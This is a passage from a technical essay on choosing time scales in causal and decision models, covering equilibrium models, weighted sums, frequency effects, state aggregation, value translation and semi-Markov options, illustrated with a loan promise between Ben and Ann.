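
If Ben borrows an extra 100 every month forever, his debt ends up 200 higher. At that level, the extra 100 he repays each month cancels the extra 100 he borrows.

This result also explains how a timeless model can contain a causal loop. Ben's debt might affect how much Ann lends him, while her lending affects his debt. Month by month, each value depends only on earlier ones, so the loop appears only when the modeller removes the dates.

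The equilibrium model leaves out the *transients*, which are the values on the way to equilibrium. Suppose Ben borrows 100 less every month. Leaving chance aside, his debt is 100 lower after one month, 150 lower after two and 175 lower after three, and the reduction approaches 200. If he promised Ann to cut his debt by 180 within three months, he breaks his promise, even though the equilibrium model correctly predicts an eventual reduction of 200.

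*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes timeless causal models as compressed versions of models that unfold over time, and gives examples where the behavior away from equilibrium matters most. If a government could fix the number of births per year and nothing else changed, the age structure of the population would stop changing after about 110 years. Most people would care more about the workforce and pension costs in the meantime, and the government would probably change the policy long before the population reached equilibrium. In the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, the two populations rise and fall in cycles. The model has an equilibrium, but a biologist who kept only that point would lose the cycles, which are usually the reason for studying the system.

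An equilibrium model also restricts which interventions we can ask about. If Ben borrows an extra 100 every other month, his debt never settles. It eventually alternates between about 67 and 133 above its average, so it has no equilibrium value for the model to represent.

### When the noise never stops

Constant noise is unrealistic for most households, because something unexpected happens every month. In *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018) studied the two equations above with fresh noise at every step. The values then keep fluctuating, but their probability distribution settles in the long run. They found that, in general, a timeless model with an arrow from X to Y can't both match this distribution and predict what happens when someone holds X fixed.

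A statistician who compares Ben's debt with his borrowing in the same month, over many months, gets a regression coefficient of

αβ / (1 − αγ) = 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

But the effect of holding X one unit higher for all time is

β / (1 − γ) = 1 / 0.5 = 2.

The two numbers differ because they imply different pasts. Ben's debt contains all of last month's borrowing, half of the previous month's, a quarter of the month before that, and so on. If we merely observe that he is borrowing 1 above average now, his borrowing was probably closer to average before: 0.5 above it last month, 0.25 the month before, and so on. His expected debt is therefore

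1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.125 + … ≈ 0.67.

If someone has held his borrowing at 1 all along, every past value is 1, and the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If his borrowing is instead set to 1 for a single month, his debt at the start of the next month rises by 1. Someone who reads only that "the coefficient of borrowing on debt is 0.67" might easily mistake 0.67 for the result in either of these two cases.

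The gap shrinks as X changes more slowly. The regression coefficient rises to 1.64 with α = 0.9 and to 1.96 with α = 0.99, close to the true long-run effect. This suggests why timeless models often work well for causes that change slowly. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite extreme, where X is pure noise and affects Y one step later. X and Y are then independent at any one moment, so a snapshot contains no sign that X causes Y.

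One response is to drop the numbers and draw only a *summary graph*, with an arrow from X to Y if any past value of X enters the equation for Y. *Causal structure learning from time series* (Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that won a competition for finding such arrows in climate data. It points out that a summary graph generally doesn't correspond to any timeless causal model consistent with the detailed one, and that the methods do not by themselves predict the effects of interventions. In Ben's case the arrow would be correct, but it would keep almost nothing about the path, since it would look the same whether his borrowing affected his debt for a day or for ten years.

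### A weighted sum of past borrowing

The regression went wrong because it compared an observation at one moment with an intervention at every moment. Janzing and colleagues repair this by spreading the cause over time too. They replace X with a weighted sum of its past values:

F(t) = X(t−1) + 0.5X(t−2) + 0.25X(t−3) + …

In general, the weights are β, βγ, βγ² and so on. (Partway through the paper β and γ trade places, and the weights here follow its opening equations.) The equation for Ben's debt then becomes

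Y(t) = F(t) + noise.

The noise in this equation is independent of everything Ben borrowed, so the coefficient is 1 whether we observe F or set it. If someone holds X at 1 forever, F is 2 and Ben's debt rises by 2, which is the correct amount. If someone imposes any other bounded sequence of borrowing on Ben, its effect on his debt at time t still depends only on F(t). A modeller can therefore talk about "setting F to 2" without specifying how much Ben borrows each month.

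This freedom is convenient for predicting debt, but it can hide a broken promise. Suppose Ben has promised never to borrow more than 300 above his average in any month. In one history, his only extra borrowing is 200 last month. In another, it is 400 the month before last. The table uses hundreds, as before.

| | 200 extra, one month ago | 400 extra, two months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum F now | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
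| Effect on debt now | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on debt next month | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on debt one month ago | 0 | 4 |
| Highest extra borrowing | 2 | 4 |
| The promise | kept | broken |

Nobody can tell from F whether the promise was kept, because F = 2 in both histories. Nor can anyone tell from F whether Ben exceeded a limit on the debt itself. If Ann never wanted Ben to owe her more than 300 above the average, he exceeded that limit only in the second history.

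The sum still contains everything about past borrowing needed to forecast Ben's debt. Next month's F is this month's X plus half of this month's F, so if Ben borrows the same amounts from now on, the two histories affect all later debts equally. Like the loan machine's "closed" state, F can be enough for forecasting but too little for judging what has already happened.

A modeller who cares about more than one month's debt can choose a different sum. Janzing and colleagues prove that, in this system, every weighted sum of Y has a matching weighted sum of X. For Ben's average debt over this month and last month, the weights on past borrowing are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, halving each time after that. This sum is 1 in the first history and 3 in the second, so it distinguishes them. But it would also be 3 if Ben had borrowed 200 extra two months ago and 300 extra last month, which keeps the promise.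 Choosing a different average therefore changes which histories have the same sum, but the sum still doesn't show whether Ben kept the promise.

Ordinary calendar averages often fail as causal variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that one can average a group of causes and a group of effects exactly in a linear model if the causes don't affect one another, each cause has the same total effect on the group of effects, and interventions set whole groups at once. Causes spread over time tend to violate the requirement of equal total effects, because earlier causes have longer to act. If Ben borrows 30 on the first day of a thirty-day month and repays nothing until the next month, all thirty of his end-of-day debts rise by 30, so his average debt rises by 30. If he borrows 30 on the last day instead, only the last end-of-day debt rises, so his average debt rises by 1. His average daily borrowing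 is 1 in both cases.

### Long averages and frequencies

The timing of events within a period matters less when the period is very long. Cinquini and colleagues use this to build a timeless model from any stable linear model in which each value depends on a fixed number of past ones. They add up a variable's departures from its mean over t steps and divide by √t. This keeps the random variation at a steady size as t grows, whereas dividing by t would shrink it to zero.

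As t grows, the distribution of these scaled sums approaches that of a timeless linear model whose coefficients are the original ones summed over all lags. For Ben, the model is X = 0.5X + noise and Y = X + 0.5Y + noise, so the effect of X on Y is 2. A regression on the scaled sums would also give 2, because observation and intervention cover the same long period. The result holds for interventions that begin at some time and continue indefinitely.

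The scaled sum doesn't preserve the order or size of individual events. Borrowing 400 extra in one month contributes as much to the sum as borrowing 100 extra in each of four months. Cinquini and colleagues use the sum as a mathematical tool for studying the original series, and don't suggest that people should care about the sum itself.

Janzing and colleagues offer another choice of variables, which addresses their own discomfort at having to use different weights for X and Y. They split both series into waves of different frequencies. Since the system is linear and its coefficients don't change over time, a wave in X affects only the wave of the same frequency in Y. For a finite record this is an approximation, and the bound on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the length T of the record grows. For a wave with a cycle of n months, the size of the effect is

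β / √(1 + γ² − 2γ cos(360°/n)).

| Pattern in Ben's borrowing | Swing in his debt for each unit of swing in borrowing |
|---|---|
| Permanent change | 2 |
| Yearly cycle | 1.61 |
| Four-month cycle | 0.89 |
| Two-month cycle | 0.67 |

Ben's debt smooths out quick changes and responds most to lasting ones. (The last figure matches the earlier regression coefficient only by coincidence.) The table is more useful than a single coefficient to someone who wants to know whether to worry about Ben's holiday spending or his rent.

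*Causal Inference on Process Graphs, Part I* (2023) extends this approach to networks of time series. If X affects Y only through M, the effect of X on Y at each frequency is the effect of X on M multiplied by the effect of M on Y at that frequency. If Ben's debt affected his stress in the same way as his borrowing affects his debt, the effect of borrowing on stress would be 2 × 2 = 4 for a permanent change but only about 0.44 for a two-month cycle.

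Such effects are useful only if someone can estimate them. *Causal Inference on Process Graphs, Part II* (2024) adapts a known criterion for deciding when one can calculate a frequency effect from observed data in a network without loops. *Asymptotic Uncertainty in the Estimation of Frequency Domain Causal Effects* (2024) includes an estimate of the effect of solar activity on the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that influences European weather. The model allows solar activity to act with delays of up to ten steps. Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers had to assume which delays to include, and their estimates depend on that choice.

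If a record of the frequencies includes the size and timing of every wave, we can reconstruct the whole path and check every promise, but the sizes alone aren't enough. Suppose Ben's extra borrowing over four months is 4, 0, 0, 0 in one history and 2, 2, 2, −2 in another. A Fourier analysis gives both histories the same wave size at each frequency, but Ben goes above 3 only in the first.

### Effects at each moment

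A modeller can also keep the dates and calculate the effect at each one, instead of looking for a timeless variable. Cinquini and colleagues define the causal effect at time t as the expected difference between the process with the intervention and the process without it, given everything that happened before the intervention began. This definition keeps the transients. For Ben's lower borrowing, it gives reductions in debt of 100, 150 and 175 in the first three months, the figures we need to check a promise with a three-month deadline.

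Under this definition, the modeller must also specify the intervention. Cinquini and colleagues distinguish *additive* interventions, which add a constant amount at every step, from *forcing* interventions, which pull a variable towards a target and come closer to fixing it there as the pull gets stronger. If someone persuades Ben to borrow 100 more each month than he otherwise would, his habits carry part of the increase forward. His monthly borrowing is higher by 100, then 150, then 175, and his debt eventually rises by 400. If someone instead fixes his borrowing at 100 above average, his debt eventually rises by only 200.

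The choice can determine whether there is a long-run effect. A constant push can't destabilize a stable linear system, but a forcing intervention can, because it may disable the feedback that kept the system stable. Cinquini and colleagues compare this to shutting the release valve on a pressurized tank. Constant pushes can also destabilize some nonlinear systems. Beretta gives an example in which the force pulling a variable back is equally strong at any distance, so any stronger constant push drives the variable away forever.

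Cinquini and colleagues tested their method on simulated loan applicants by raising each applicant's expertise and tracking the effect on their credit score. The estimates had no measurable error one step ahead, but this means little because the intervention takes at least three steps to affect the score. The errors were still small at ten steps, which is better evidence, although the data are simulated and the researchers assume that the modeller already knows the causal graph.

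Another of their examples concerns two applicants who have similar scores when the intervention begins but different histories. One might have reached the acceptance threshold without help, while the other may not reach it even with the intervention. A snapshot would not show this difference. To tell whether an applicant earned a better score through the training, a lender needs to know what would have happened without it, which depends on the applicant's history.

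Even a causal effect at every date is an average, and averages can hide who did what. The same problem affects a richer description in Beretta's thesis, which uses *stochastic differential equations*. These describe systems in which random shocks arrive continuously instead of once per step. From such an equation, one can derive the probability distribution of a variable at each moment. Beretta notes that these distributions work as well as the original process for tracking means and variances. But they don't link one moment to the next. Suppose one of two borrowers is over the limit in January and one is over it in February. Each month's distribution is the same whether it was the same person both times or each of them once, but one person broke the rule in the first case and two did in the second.

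Beretta also proposes a way to calculate long-run distributions without simulating the system. The method freezes the first cause at some value, finds the distribution its effect settles into, and continues down the causal order. The thesis treats this as the distribution we would observe whenever the cause happened to have that value. This looks mistaken, for the same reason that Ben's regression coefficient was 0.67 and not 2. Suppose X drifts back towards 0 and Y drifts towards X, both at rate 1 and each with its own random shocks. If we freeze X at 1, Y averages 1. If X fluctuates freely and we observe it at 1, Y averages only 0.5, because X was probably lower shortly before. The method works approximately if causes change much more slowly than their effects settle.

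### Whole paths as variables

*Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Boeken and Mooij, 2026) keeps the most information about histories. In its models, each variable is an entire path over a period, and an intervention replaces the whole path with another. The causal graph has no dates, but its variables retain the full paths. "Never exceed 3" is therefore a property of one variable, and we can ask how an intervention changes the probability that Ben complies.

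They also split a period into intervals and treat each piece of a path as a separate variable. Their running example is the repressilator, a network of genes in *E. coli* that suppress one another in a loop and so produce oscillations. In a simulation, they switch off one gene for the first half of the period and then release it. The system then returns to its usual behaviour. An equilibrium model could not represent an intervention that ends.

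Under suitable conditions, a modeller can drop some of the intervals without changing the probabilities or the effects of interventions for the rest, but the dropped intervals may contain effects that matter. If A affects B and B returns to its old level before the next measurement, a model that includes only the measurement times has no arrow from A to B. For example, if Ben borrows 100 on the 3rd of each month and repays it on the 20th, his month-end balances show neither the loan nor the kept promise.

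Sparse measurements can also add apparent connections. In the repressilator, two of the proteins are independent once we know the complete path of a third, but they may not be if we know that path at only three moments. Boeken and Mooij conclude that a causal graph inferred from such measurements need not match the underlying system.

Estimating an effect can be very difficult when each variable is a whole path with infinitely many points, and the demonstration of how to discover a causal graph assumes a perfect test of independence between paths. So for most practical purposes, people will still have to choose a coarser description.

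### A checklist for choosing a time scale

Before averaging anything, a modeller should answer these questions:

1. **Which effects matter?** If only the eventual level of Ben's debt matters, an equilibrium model may be enough. If the debt at one particular date matters, a weighted sum of past borrowing is enough. If the response to regular cycles matters, the modeller needs frequencies. A limit on every month's borrowing depends on the peak, which none of these variables contains on its own.
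2. **Which interventions should the model cover?** Holding a variable fixed forever, adding to it every month and changing it once have different effects. The coarse model must have a counterpart for each intervention that somebody might actually carry out, including any that stop after a while.
3. **Which intermediate times matter?** These include deadlines, the dates when someone checks the accounts, and any period in which a temporary effect could do harm. If the value depends on the order of two events, they shouldn't fall into the same period unless the summary records their order.

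The modeller can test the answers by looking for two histories that have the same summary but deserve different verdicts, as with the 200 and the 400 above. Failing to find such a pair doesn't prove the summary is safe, because the modeller may not have looked hard enough.

The original loan is an easier case than a limit on monthly borrowing. Ben can pay on any day up to the deadline, all at once or in instalments, so his total payments to Ann over days 1 to 30 are enough to decide whether he kept his promise. His total over days 1 to 31 is not enough, because he might have paid on day 31, after the deadline. Extending the period even one day past the deadline can therefore lose the information needed to judge the promise.

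## Carrying a value from one time scale to another

A 31-day total of Ben's payments can't show whether he met a deadline on day 30, because the total is the same whether he paid on day 30 or day 31. In general, we can restate a value in terms of summaries exactly when it is constant on every fibre, that is, on every set of histories with the same summary.

To prove this, write σ(h) for the summary of a history h. Restating the value V means finding a function W on summaries such that

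V(h) = W(σ(h)) for every history h.

Suppose W exists. If h and h′ have the same summary, then V(h) = W(σ(h)) = W(σ(h′)) = V(h′), so V is constant on every fibre. Conversely, suppose V is constant on every fibre, and let W(s) be the value that all histories with summary s share. Then V(h) = W(σ(h)) for every h.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) studies maps φ from histories to a small set of states. Hutter notes that merging histories can succeed only if the quantities of interest are functions of the merged states, and he calls such functions φ-uniform.

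If the condition fails, we can measure how badly. Define the loss L as the largest difference in value between two histories in the same fibre:

L = max |V(h) − V(h′)| over all h and h′ with σ(h) = σ(h′).

If the summary keeps only closing balances, L is 0 for total wealth and 10 for a promise whose breach costs 10. Anyone who assigns a single number to each summary will be wrong by at least L/2 for some history, so by at least 5 for the promise. The loss can be much larger for desert. Suppose Ann and Ben pick 100 kilos of fruit between them, and the summary records only that Ann earned 80 and Ben earned 20. The misfit is 0 if Ann picked 80 kilos and 160 if she picked none.

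L doesn't depend on how common the bad histories are, so a single breach in a million histories still gives a loss of 10. This is strict, but weighting histories by probability causes other problems, as the concert example below shows.

When we summarize daily records by month and then by year, we can check the condition in stages. We first restate the value in terms of the monthly summaries, then check whether it is constant across monthly summaries that share a yearly summary. The loss never decreases from one stage to the next, because each stage only merges more histories.

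### From coarse to fine

Formally, we can always carry a value from a coarse time scale to a finer one. Given a value W on daily records, we can define V(h) = W(σ(h)) on minute-by-minute histories, and V is constant on every fibre of σ. But the coarse concept may not determine which σ to use.

Suppose Ben sends the 100 at 23:59 on day 30 and Ann's account receives it at 00:01 on day 31. Ben kept his promise if σ dates a payment by when it is sent, but broke it if σ dates a payment by when it is received. Both maps give the same date to every transfer that starts and finishes on the same day, so people who used daily records may never have noticed that there was a choice. The loss is 0 for both maps, so it can't be used to choose between them.

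The purpose of the promise might determine which time counts. If Ann needed the money in her account before her rent went out at midnight, the time of receipt should count. If she only wanted Ben to act promptly, the time of sending seems more relevant. If neither of them had thought about it, the detailed record should include both times, and whether Ben kept his promise should be left undecided until they agree.

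A value that comes from a coarse model also doesn't depend on anything else the finer model adds. A payment after three reminders gets the same value as an unprompted one. Ann may want this, but she could hardly have decided it while her records contained no reminders.

### Averages and worst cases

When histories with the same summary have different values, a modeller can average the values, take the worst one, refine the summary or keep a separate flag. The first two options leave the summary unchanged and assign one number to all the histories that share it.

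Suppose that in past records, 95% of the histories behind the final balances (500, 300) contain a kept promise. A breach lowers a history's value by 10, so the average penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This is a fair estimate for a history picked at random from those records, but a poor guide to planning. Say Ben knows that if he doesn't repay Ann, her aunt will give her 100, and he wants to spend his own 100 on a concert worth 1 to him. The final balances are (500, 300) whether he repays Ann or goes to the concert.

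| | Repay Ann | Go to the concert |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0 | 1 |
| Average charge for the final balances | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Apparent value | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| True charge | 0 | −10 |
| True value | 0 | −9 |

The plan that never repays gets a charge of 0.5, but its true cost is 10. The 95% figure describes what people did in the past, and choosing the concert changes which histories occur.

Updating the average doesn't solve the problem. If Ben always goes to concerts and the average charge rises to 10, repaying Ann appears to be worth −10 and the concert −9, so the concert still looks better. Any charge that depends only on the final balances is the same for both plans, so it cancels out of the comparison. This is also true of the worst-case charge, which is 10 from the start. It never understates how bad a breach is, and it might steer Ben towards a plan with different final balances,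 but it can't make repaying Ann look better than the concert.

Averaging can reverse the ranking of two actions when one is better in every state. In an example from Hutter, an agent cares only about its next reward. In state 0, action α gives a reward of 1/6 and action β gives 0. In state 1, α gives 1 and β gives 1/2. α is better in both states, but it always leads to state 0, while β leads to each state half the time. If we merge the states and weight them by how often each action leads to them in the long run, α gives 1/6 and β gives ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 1/4, so β looks better.

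Hutter also proves that if the value of each action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, is nearly constant within every fibre, planning with the merged states loses little, whatever weights the modeller uses. The choice of weights can cause a large loss only when the values within a fibre differ substantially.

This can't be detected from the merged model alone. Hutter points out that even a summary that merges all histories into one state yields a solution that satisfies its own equations exactly. He suggests comparing a summary with a finer one. If the finer one assigns different values or best actions to states that the coarser one merges, the coarser one may lead to worse decisions.

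Averaging is easier to defend when the plan can't change the weights. Suppose on day 25 Ben has forgotten whether he repaid Ann, and people in his position have repaid 95% of the time. An unnecessary payment counts as a loss of 1 and a breach as a loss of 10.

| What Ben relies on | Pay Ann 100 | Pay nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | −0.95 | −0.5 | pay nothing |
| The worst case | −1 | −10 | pay |
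| A flag for "repaid" | −1 | 0 | pay nothing |
| A flag for "not repaid" | 0 | −10 | pay |

What Ben did before day 25 is fixed, so his choice now doesn't affect the 95%. If he has no way to find out, paying nothing has the higher expected value. Someone who thinks people shouldn't gamble with promises could reasonably decide by the worst case instead and accept probably wasting 1. With a flag, Ben wouldn't face this choice.

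In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to plan with merged states. A planner can average the transition probabilities, keep the range from the lowest to the highest, or treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks one of the original states and the planner then acts. They prove that the ranges and the game give lower and upper bounds on the true value. Averaging gives no such guarantee. In their counterexample, the best plan reaches its goal with probability 0.6, but averaging gives 0.5 for one way of merging the states and 1 for another.

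In their tests on standard benchmarks, averages often produced nearly optimal plans but sometimes very bad ones, and the game performed best overall. In the day 25 example, the game would give the exact value of 0, because Ben would learn before acting whether he had repaid. But whoever carries out the plan then needs the information that the summary dropped.

Averages can also answer a well-defined causal question. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, use them to build coarse models from groups whose members have different effects. In their example, an insurance claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under another. If the coarse model has only the category "cheap", they interpret an intervention that sets the plan to "cheap" as a random choice between the two, with the probabilities that each company normally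 uses. At a company where four in five cheap plans are the good one, the result is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

At a company with the opposite mix, it is 0.26. The coarse model therefore needs an arrow from the company to the success of the claim, although the company affects the claim only through the plan. The model gives exact answers to questions of this kind, but a customer who can choose between the two cheap plans should ignore the 0.74 and ask for the good one.

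### Refining the summary or keeping a flag

Refining a summary means splitting its fibres. A shorter time step may split the wrong ones, since even daily balances can't separate the repayment history from the windfall history. A flag recording V(h) splits exactly those fibres that contain histories with different values of V. The pair (σ(h), V(h)) is the coarsest refinement of σ that preserves V, because any summary that determines both σ(h) and V(h) also determines the pair. For a finished loan, the flag adds at most one yes-or-no entry.

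While the loan is open, the flag has to be an evaluative statistic, such as the state of the loan machine, because a provisional verdict is not enough. Separate monthly records need slightly more information. Suppose Ben borrows in March with a deadline in April, and a different clerk summarizes each month. The April clerk sees a payment of 100 to Ann but may not know whether Ben owed her anything. The April record should therefore state how the month changes each possible starting status: "owed" becomes "kept", while "none", "kept" and "broken" stay the same. Anyone joining the two records can then apply this rule to Ben's status at the end of March.

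A different summary with the same number of values may also work. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim return to the cholesterol example with a simple model in which LDL and HDL are each high or low. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. The sum of LDL and HDL merges "only LDL is high" with "only HDL is high", which have different probabilities of heart disease. LDL minus HDL merges "both are high" with "both are low", which have the same probability. The sum and the difference each take three values, but only the difference preserves the effect on heart disease.

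The main drawback of a flag is that it protects only the value somebody thought of in advance. A more detailed record takes up more space, but people can also use it to answer questions that come up later.

### Making the verdict a variable

A flag stores a verdict that somebody has already reached. A planner also needs to predict how its actions would change the verdict, which a causal model can do if the verdict is one of its variables. Let the verdict K be 1 if Ben's payments to Ann by day 30 reach 100, and 0 otherwise. K has an equation and causes like any other variable, and the modeller can require the coarse model to preserve it.

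This connects the fibre condition to Xia and Bareinboim's *abstract invariance condition*. Their summary maps group variables into clusters and then group the values within each cluster. The condition requires any two detailed settings with the same summary to have the same effect on every coarse variable, whatever the noise. They prove that a coarse model can correctly answer every interventional and counterfactual question about its variables if and only if the condition holds for the detailed model or for another model that gives all the same answers.

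Without K, the loan satisfies the condition when the coarse model merges Ben's repayment P and Ann's windfall W into "money in", because Ann's closing balance depends only on their sum. With K, the condition fails, because the settings P = 100, W = 0 and P = 0, W = 100 have the same sum, but K is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The modeller can restore the condition by also recording whether P reached 100. The balance then depends on the sum, and K depends on the new entry. For K, the invariance condition is the fibre condition applied to K's causes.

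K needs a cluster of its own, because the method drops any variable outside the clusters. But if the coarse model contained only "money in" and K, without the new entry, it would satisfy the fibre condition but violate the invariance condition. An auditor could read the verdict from K, but a planner who set "money in" to 100 couldn't work out K, because K depends on who paid.

Other methods impose similar requirements for different reasons. In their work on repeated choices, Zennaro and colleagues assume that the variable the agent wants to optimize maps to a single variable in the coarse model, with no other factor merged into it. This would stop a modeller from blending the promise into total wealth. It isn't quite enough, because they allow the variable's resolution to change, and a coarse K with only one possible value would carry no information. Schmidt and colleagues require that no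 group mix target states with other states. If "broken" is the target, this keeps breaches separate. They adopt the requirement mainly to simplify their definitions, and a modeller can always meet it by splitting the mixed groups.

A modeller could decide which causes of K to keep by borrowing from *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Its method learns which variables affect the reward, keeps those and everything that influences them, and drops the rest. If the reward depends on K, the summary would keep Ben's payments and whatever affects his ability or willingness to pay. It would drop Ann's windfall, unless the windfall makes Ben less likely to repay her.

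All this depends on having the right equation for K. The equation has to specify whether the time of sending or the time of receipt counts, and no condition on the summary can correct a mistake in the equation.

### Translating a value into a new model

De Blanc's method for an agent in an ontological crisis is another form of averaging. If φ assigns the new state s a probability φ(o | s) of corresponding to each old state o, the translated utility is

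U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over all old states o.

De Blanc defines utility on states rather than histories, so the old states must already include a record of the promise, such as the state of the loan machine. Even then, the method may handle the promise badly, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose the old model has two permanent states, "kept" and "broken", with the same sensor readings, and the new model has a single state, "closed". The only thing to choose is q, the probability that φ assigns to "kept". De Blanc's criterion penalizes φ if translating an old state into the new model and back gives the wrong transitions. Here the round trip returns "kept" to "kept" with probability q, and "broken" to "broken" with probability 1 − q. For each action, the total penalty is

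−log q − log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = ½. If a breach is worth −10, "closed" gets a value of −5, even if people kept 95% of their promises. The criterion gives every old state equal weight and takes no account of how often it occurs or what it is worth.

The translation can also go wrong when the new model has separate states for "kept" and "broken". De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If both states are permanent and look the same to the sensors, matching "kept" with "broken" scores as well as the correct match, and the translated value may be reversed. Adding the state "owed" and the act of paying removes the tie. The agent has the same actions in both models, and paying leads from "owed" to "kept", so only the correct match reproduces the transitions. The method is therefore more likely to work if the new model represents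 how promises are kept, not just their results.

A change of time scale is even harder to handle, because the method compares single steps and assumes the same actions and sensor readings in both models. Thirty daily choices between paying and not paying make about a billion possible sequences, and a monthly model can't treat each one as a separate action. One could extend the method to compare a monthly step with thirty daily steps. But if it compared only the states at the start and end of the month, it would miss a deadline in the middle unless those states recorded whether it was met. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, so these problems are better treated as gaps in an early proposal than as refutations of it.

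One repair is to apply the fibre condition to φ. The agent would accept a translation only if all the old states that φ assigns to a given new state have the same utility. "Closed" fails this test, so the agent would have to add a flag for the promise to its new model. It would have to set the flag before discarding its old records, because it could not work out the flag's value from the new model later.

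## Macro-actions and how they are carried out

De Blanc's method can't carry a goal over to a monthly model because it has no way to treat thirty daily choices as one action. Planners in reinforcement learning solve this with macro-actions. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) call a macro-action an *option* and define it by the states in which it may start, the policy that picks actions while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state it reaches. "Open the door", for example, may start wherever there is a door, consists of grasping and turning the knob, and stops once the door is open. A single action is an option that always lasts one step.

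An option can also depend on what has happened since it began, for example by ending after ten days. It cannot depend on anything earlier, which is a problem when an action is acceptable only because of something that happened before the option began.

### What the planner's model contains

Suppose an option starts in state s and stops in state s′ after k steps, where both s′ and k may be random. The discounted total reward splits at the moment the option stops:

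r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

V(s′) is the value of everything that follows. The planner needs one number for the rewards up to step k, their expected sum R(s). For the last term, it needs to know where the option is likely to stop and how late. Sutton and colleagues combine the two in a discounted probability for each end state:

P(s′ | s) = Σ γᵏ × (probability of stopping in s′ after exactly k steps), summed over all k.

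The value of the option is then R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) × V(s′), summed over all end states.

A *semi-Markov decision process* is a decision process in which an action's duration can vary. Sutton and colleagues show that an ordinary Markov decision process becomes one if the agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each to its end. The starting state and the option determine the probabilities of all rewards, end states and durations, so standard planning methods still work. If the models are correct, the plan achieves exactly the value the planner calculated, though a plan made of single actions might achieve more. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a simple special case in which every macro-action lasts τ steps, so each decision has the same discount, γ^τ.

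The model leaves out the path an option takes. Sutton and colleagues describe the basic way of learning the model as jumping from the start of an option to its end, "ignoring what happens along the way". The model doesn't keep the duration either. With γ = 0.9, P = 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 both for an option that always takes four steps and for one that takes three steps with probability 9/19 and five steps otherwise. If Ben's deadline falls after the fourth step, the second option misses it more than half the time, and the planner can't detect this unless the state includes the date.

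### A private file

Suppose Ann's bank uses software to report on whether Ben can repay his loan. The software has two options, with γ = 0.9. Both take four steps, end with a finished report and earn 10 on the last step, so both have

R = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

before counting anything that follows. One of them opens Ben's private medical file on its second step. R and P are the same for both, so the planner has no reason to prefer either.

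If the bank charges 3 for opening the file, at the step where it happens, that option's reward falls to

7.29 − 0.9 × 3 = 4.59.

The planner now avoids it, even though its model contains no file, because R adds up everything the software earns or loses along the way. A semi-Markov model can therefore respect a process value if somebody turns that value into rewards for single steps before building the model. A bank that assigned rewards only to finished reports would be too late. (The 4.59 is still no record of the breach, since an option that never opened the file and earned about 6.30 at the end would have the same R.)

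A fixed penalty stops working if Ben's consent makes opening the file acceptable. Suppose also that the file improves the report, so the option that leaves it closed earns only 8.

| | Ben has consented | Ben has not consented |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 7.29 | 4.59 |
| Leave it closed | 5.83 | 5.83 |

The planner should open the file only when Ben has agreed (the first column). A fixed penalty can't ensure this, because it lowers the value of opening the file by the same amount in both columns. If the penalty is above 1.62, the planner leaves the file closed even when Ben has agreed, and if it is lower, the planner opens the file even when he hasn't.

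The result about semi-Markov decision processes also doesn't apply here, because the reward depends on whether Ben consented before the option began, and a state that describes only the report doesn't include that. With a reward machine that tracks consent, the result applies again to options that start and stop in pairs of world state and machine state.

### Reporting the end state and the machine state together

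For each starting pair (s, u), where u is the machine state, the option model must include R(s, u) and the discounted probability P(s′, u′ | s, u) of each end pair. Separate distributions for s′ and u′ are not enough.

Suppose Ben has promised to repay Ann, and he works for a week. At the end he has either 100 or nothing, each with probability ½, and he has either repaid her or still owes her, each with probability ½. Breaking the promise carries a penalty of 10. If he has nothing exactly when he has already repaid her, he can pay whenever he still owes, so his expected loss is 0. If he has nothing exactly when he still owes her, he will break his promise half the time, so his expected loss before discounting is 5. The separate distributions of his money and of the promise's status are the same in both cases.

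This makes the model larger. With four machine states, there are four times as many starting pairs and up to sixteen times as many probabilities. Many of these are zero, because a kept promise never becomes unpaid again. A learner also doesn't have to study every pair from scratch, since the machine state doesn't affect how the world moves. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) uses this to bound the reward an agent loses while learning. The paper covers single actions, but it gives an idea of the saving. With 100 world states, four actions, four machine states and three relevant events, one of its bounds is about a quarter of the corresponding bound for a learner that treats every pair as unrelated, ignoring constants and logarithms.

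### Chaining options

A planner that works with months also needs to combine them into years. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, write each option's model as a list of rewards R and a table of discounted probabilities P. If the agent runs option 1 and then option 2, the model of the whole chain is

R = R₁ + P₁R₂ and P = P₁P₂.

When the planner chains two options, the total reward is the first option's reward plus the discounted reward of the second, starting from wherever the first one stopped. The chain has the same form as a single option, so the planner can chain it again. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that this allows planning on many levels. The rule doesn't depend on what the states represent, so it works equally well when each state is a pair that includes a machine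 state.

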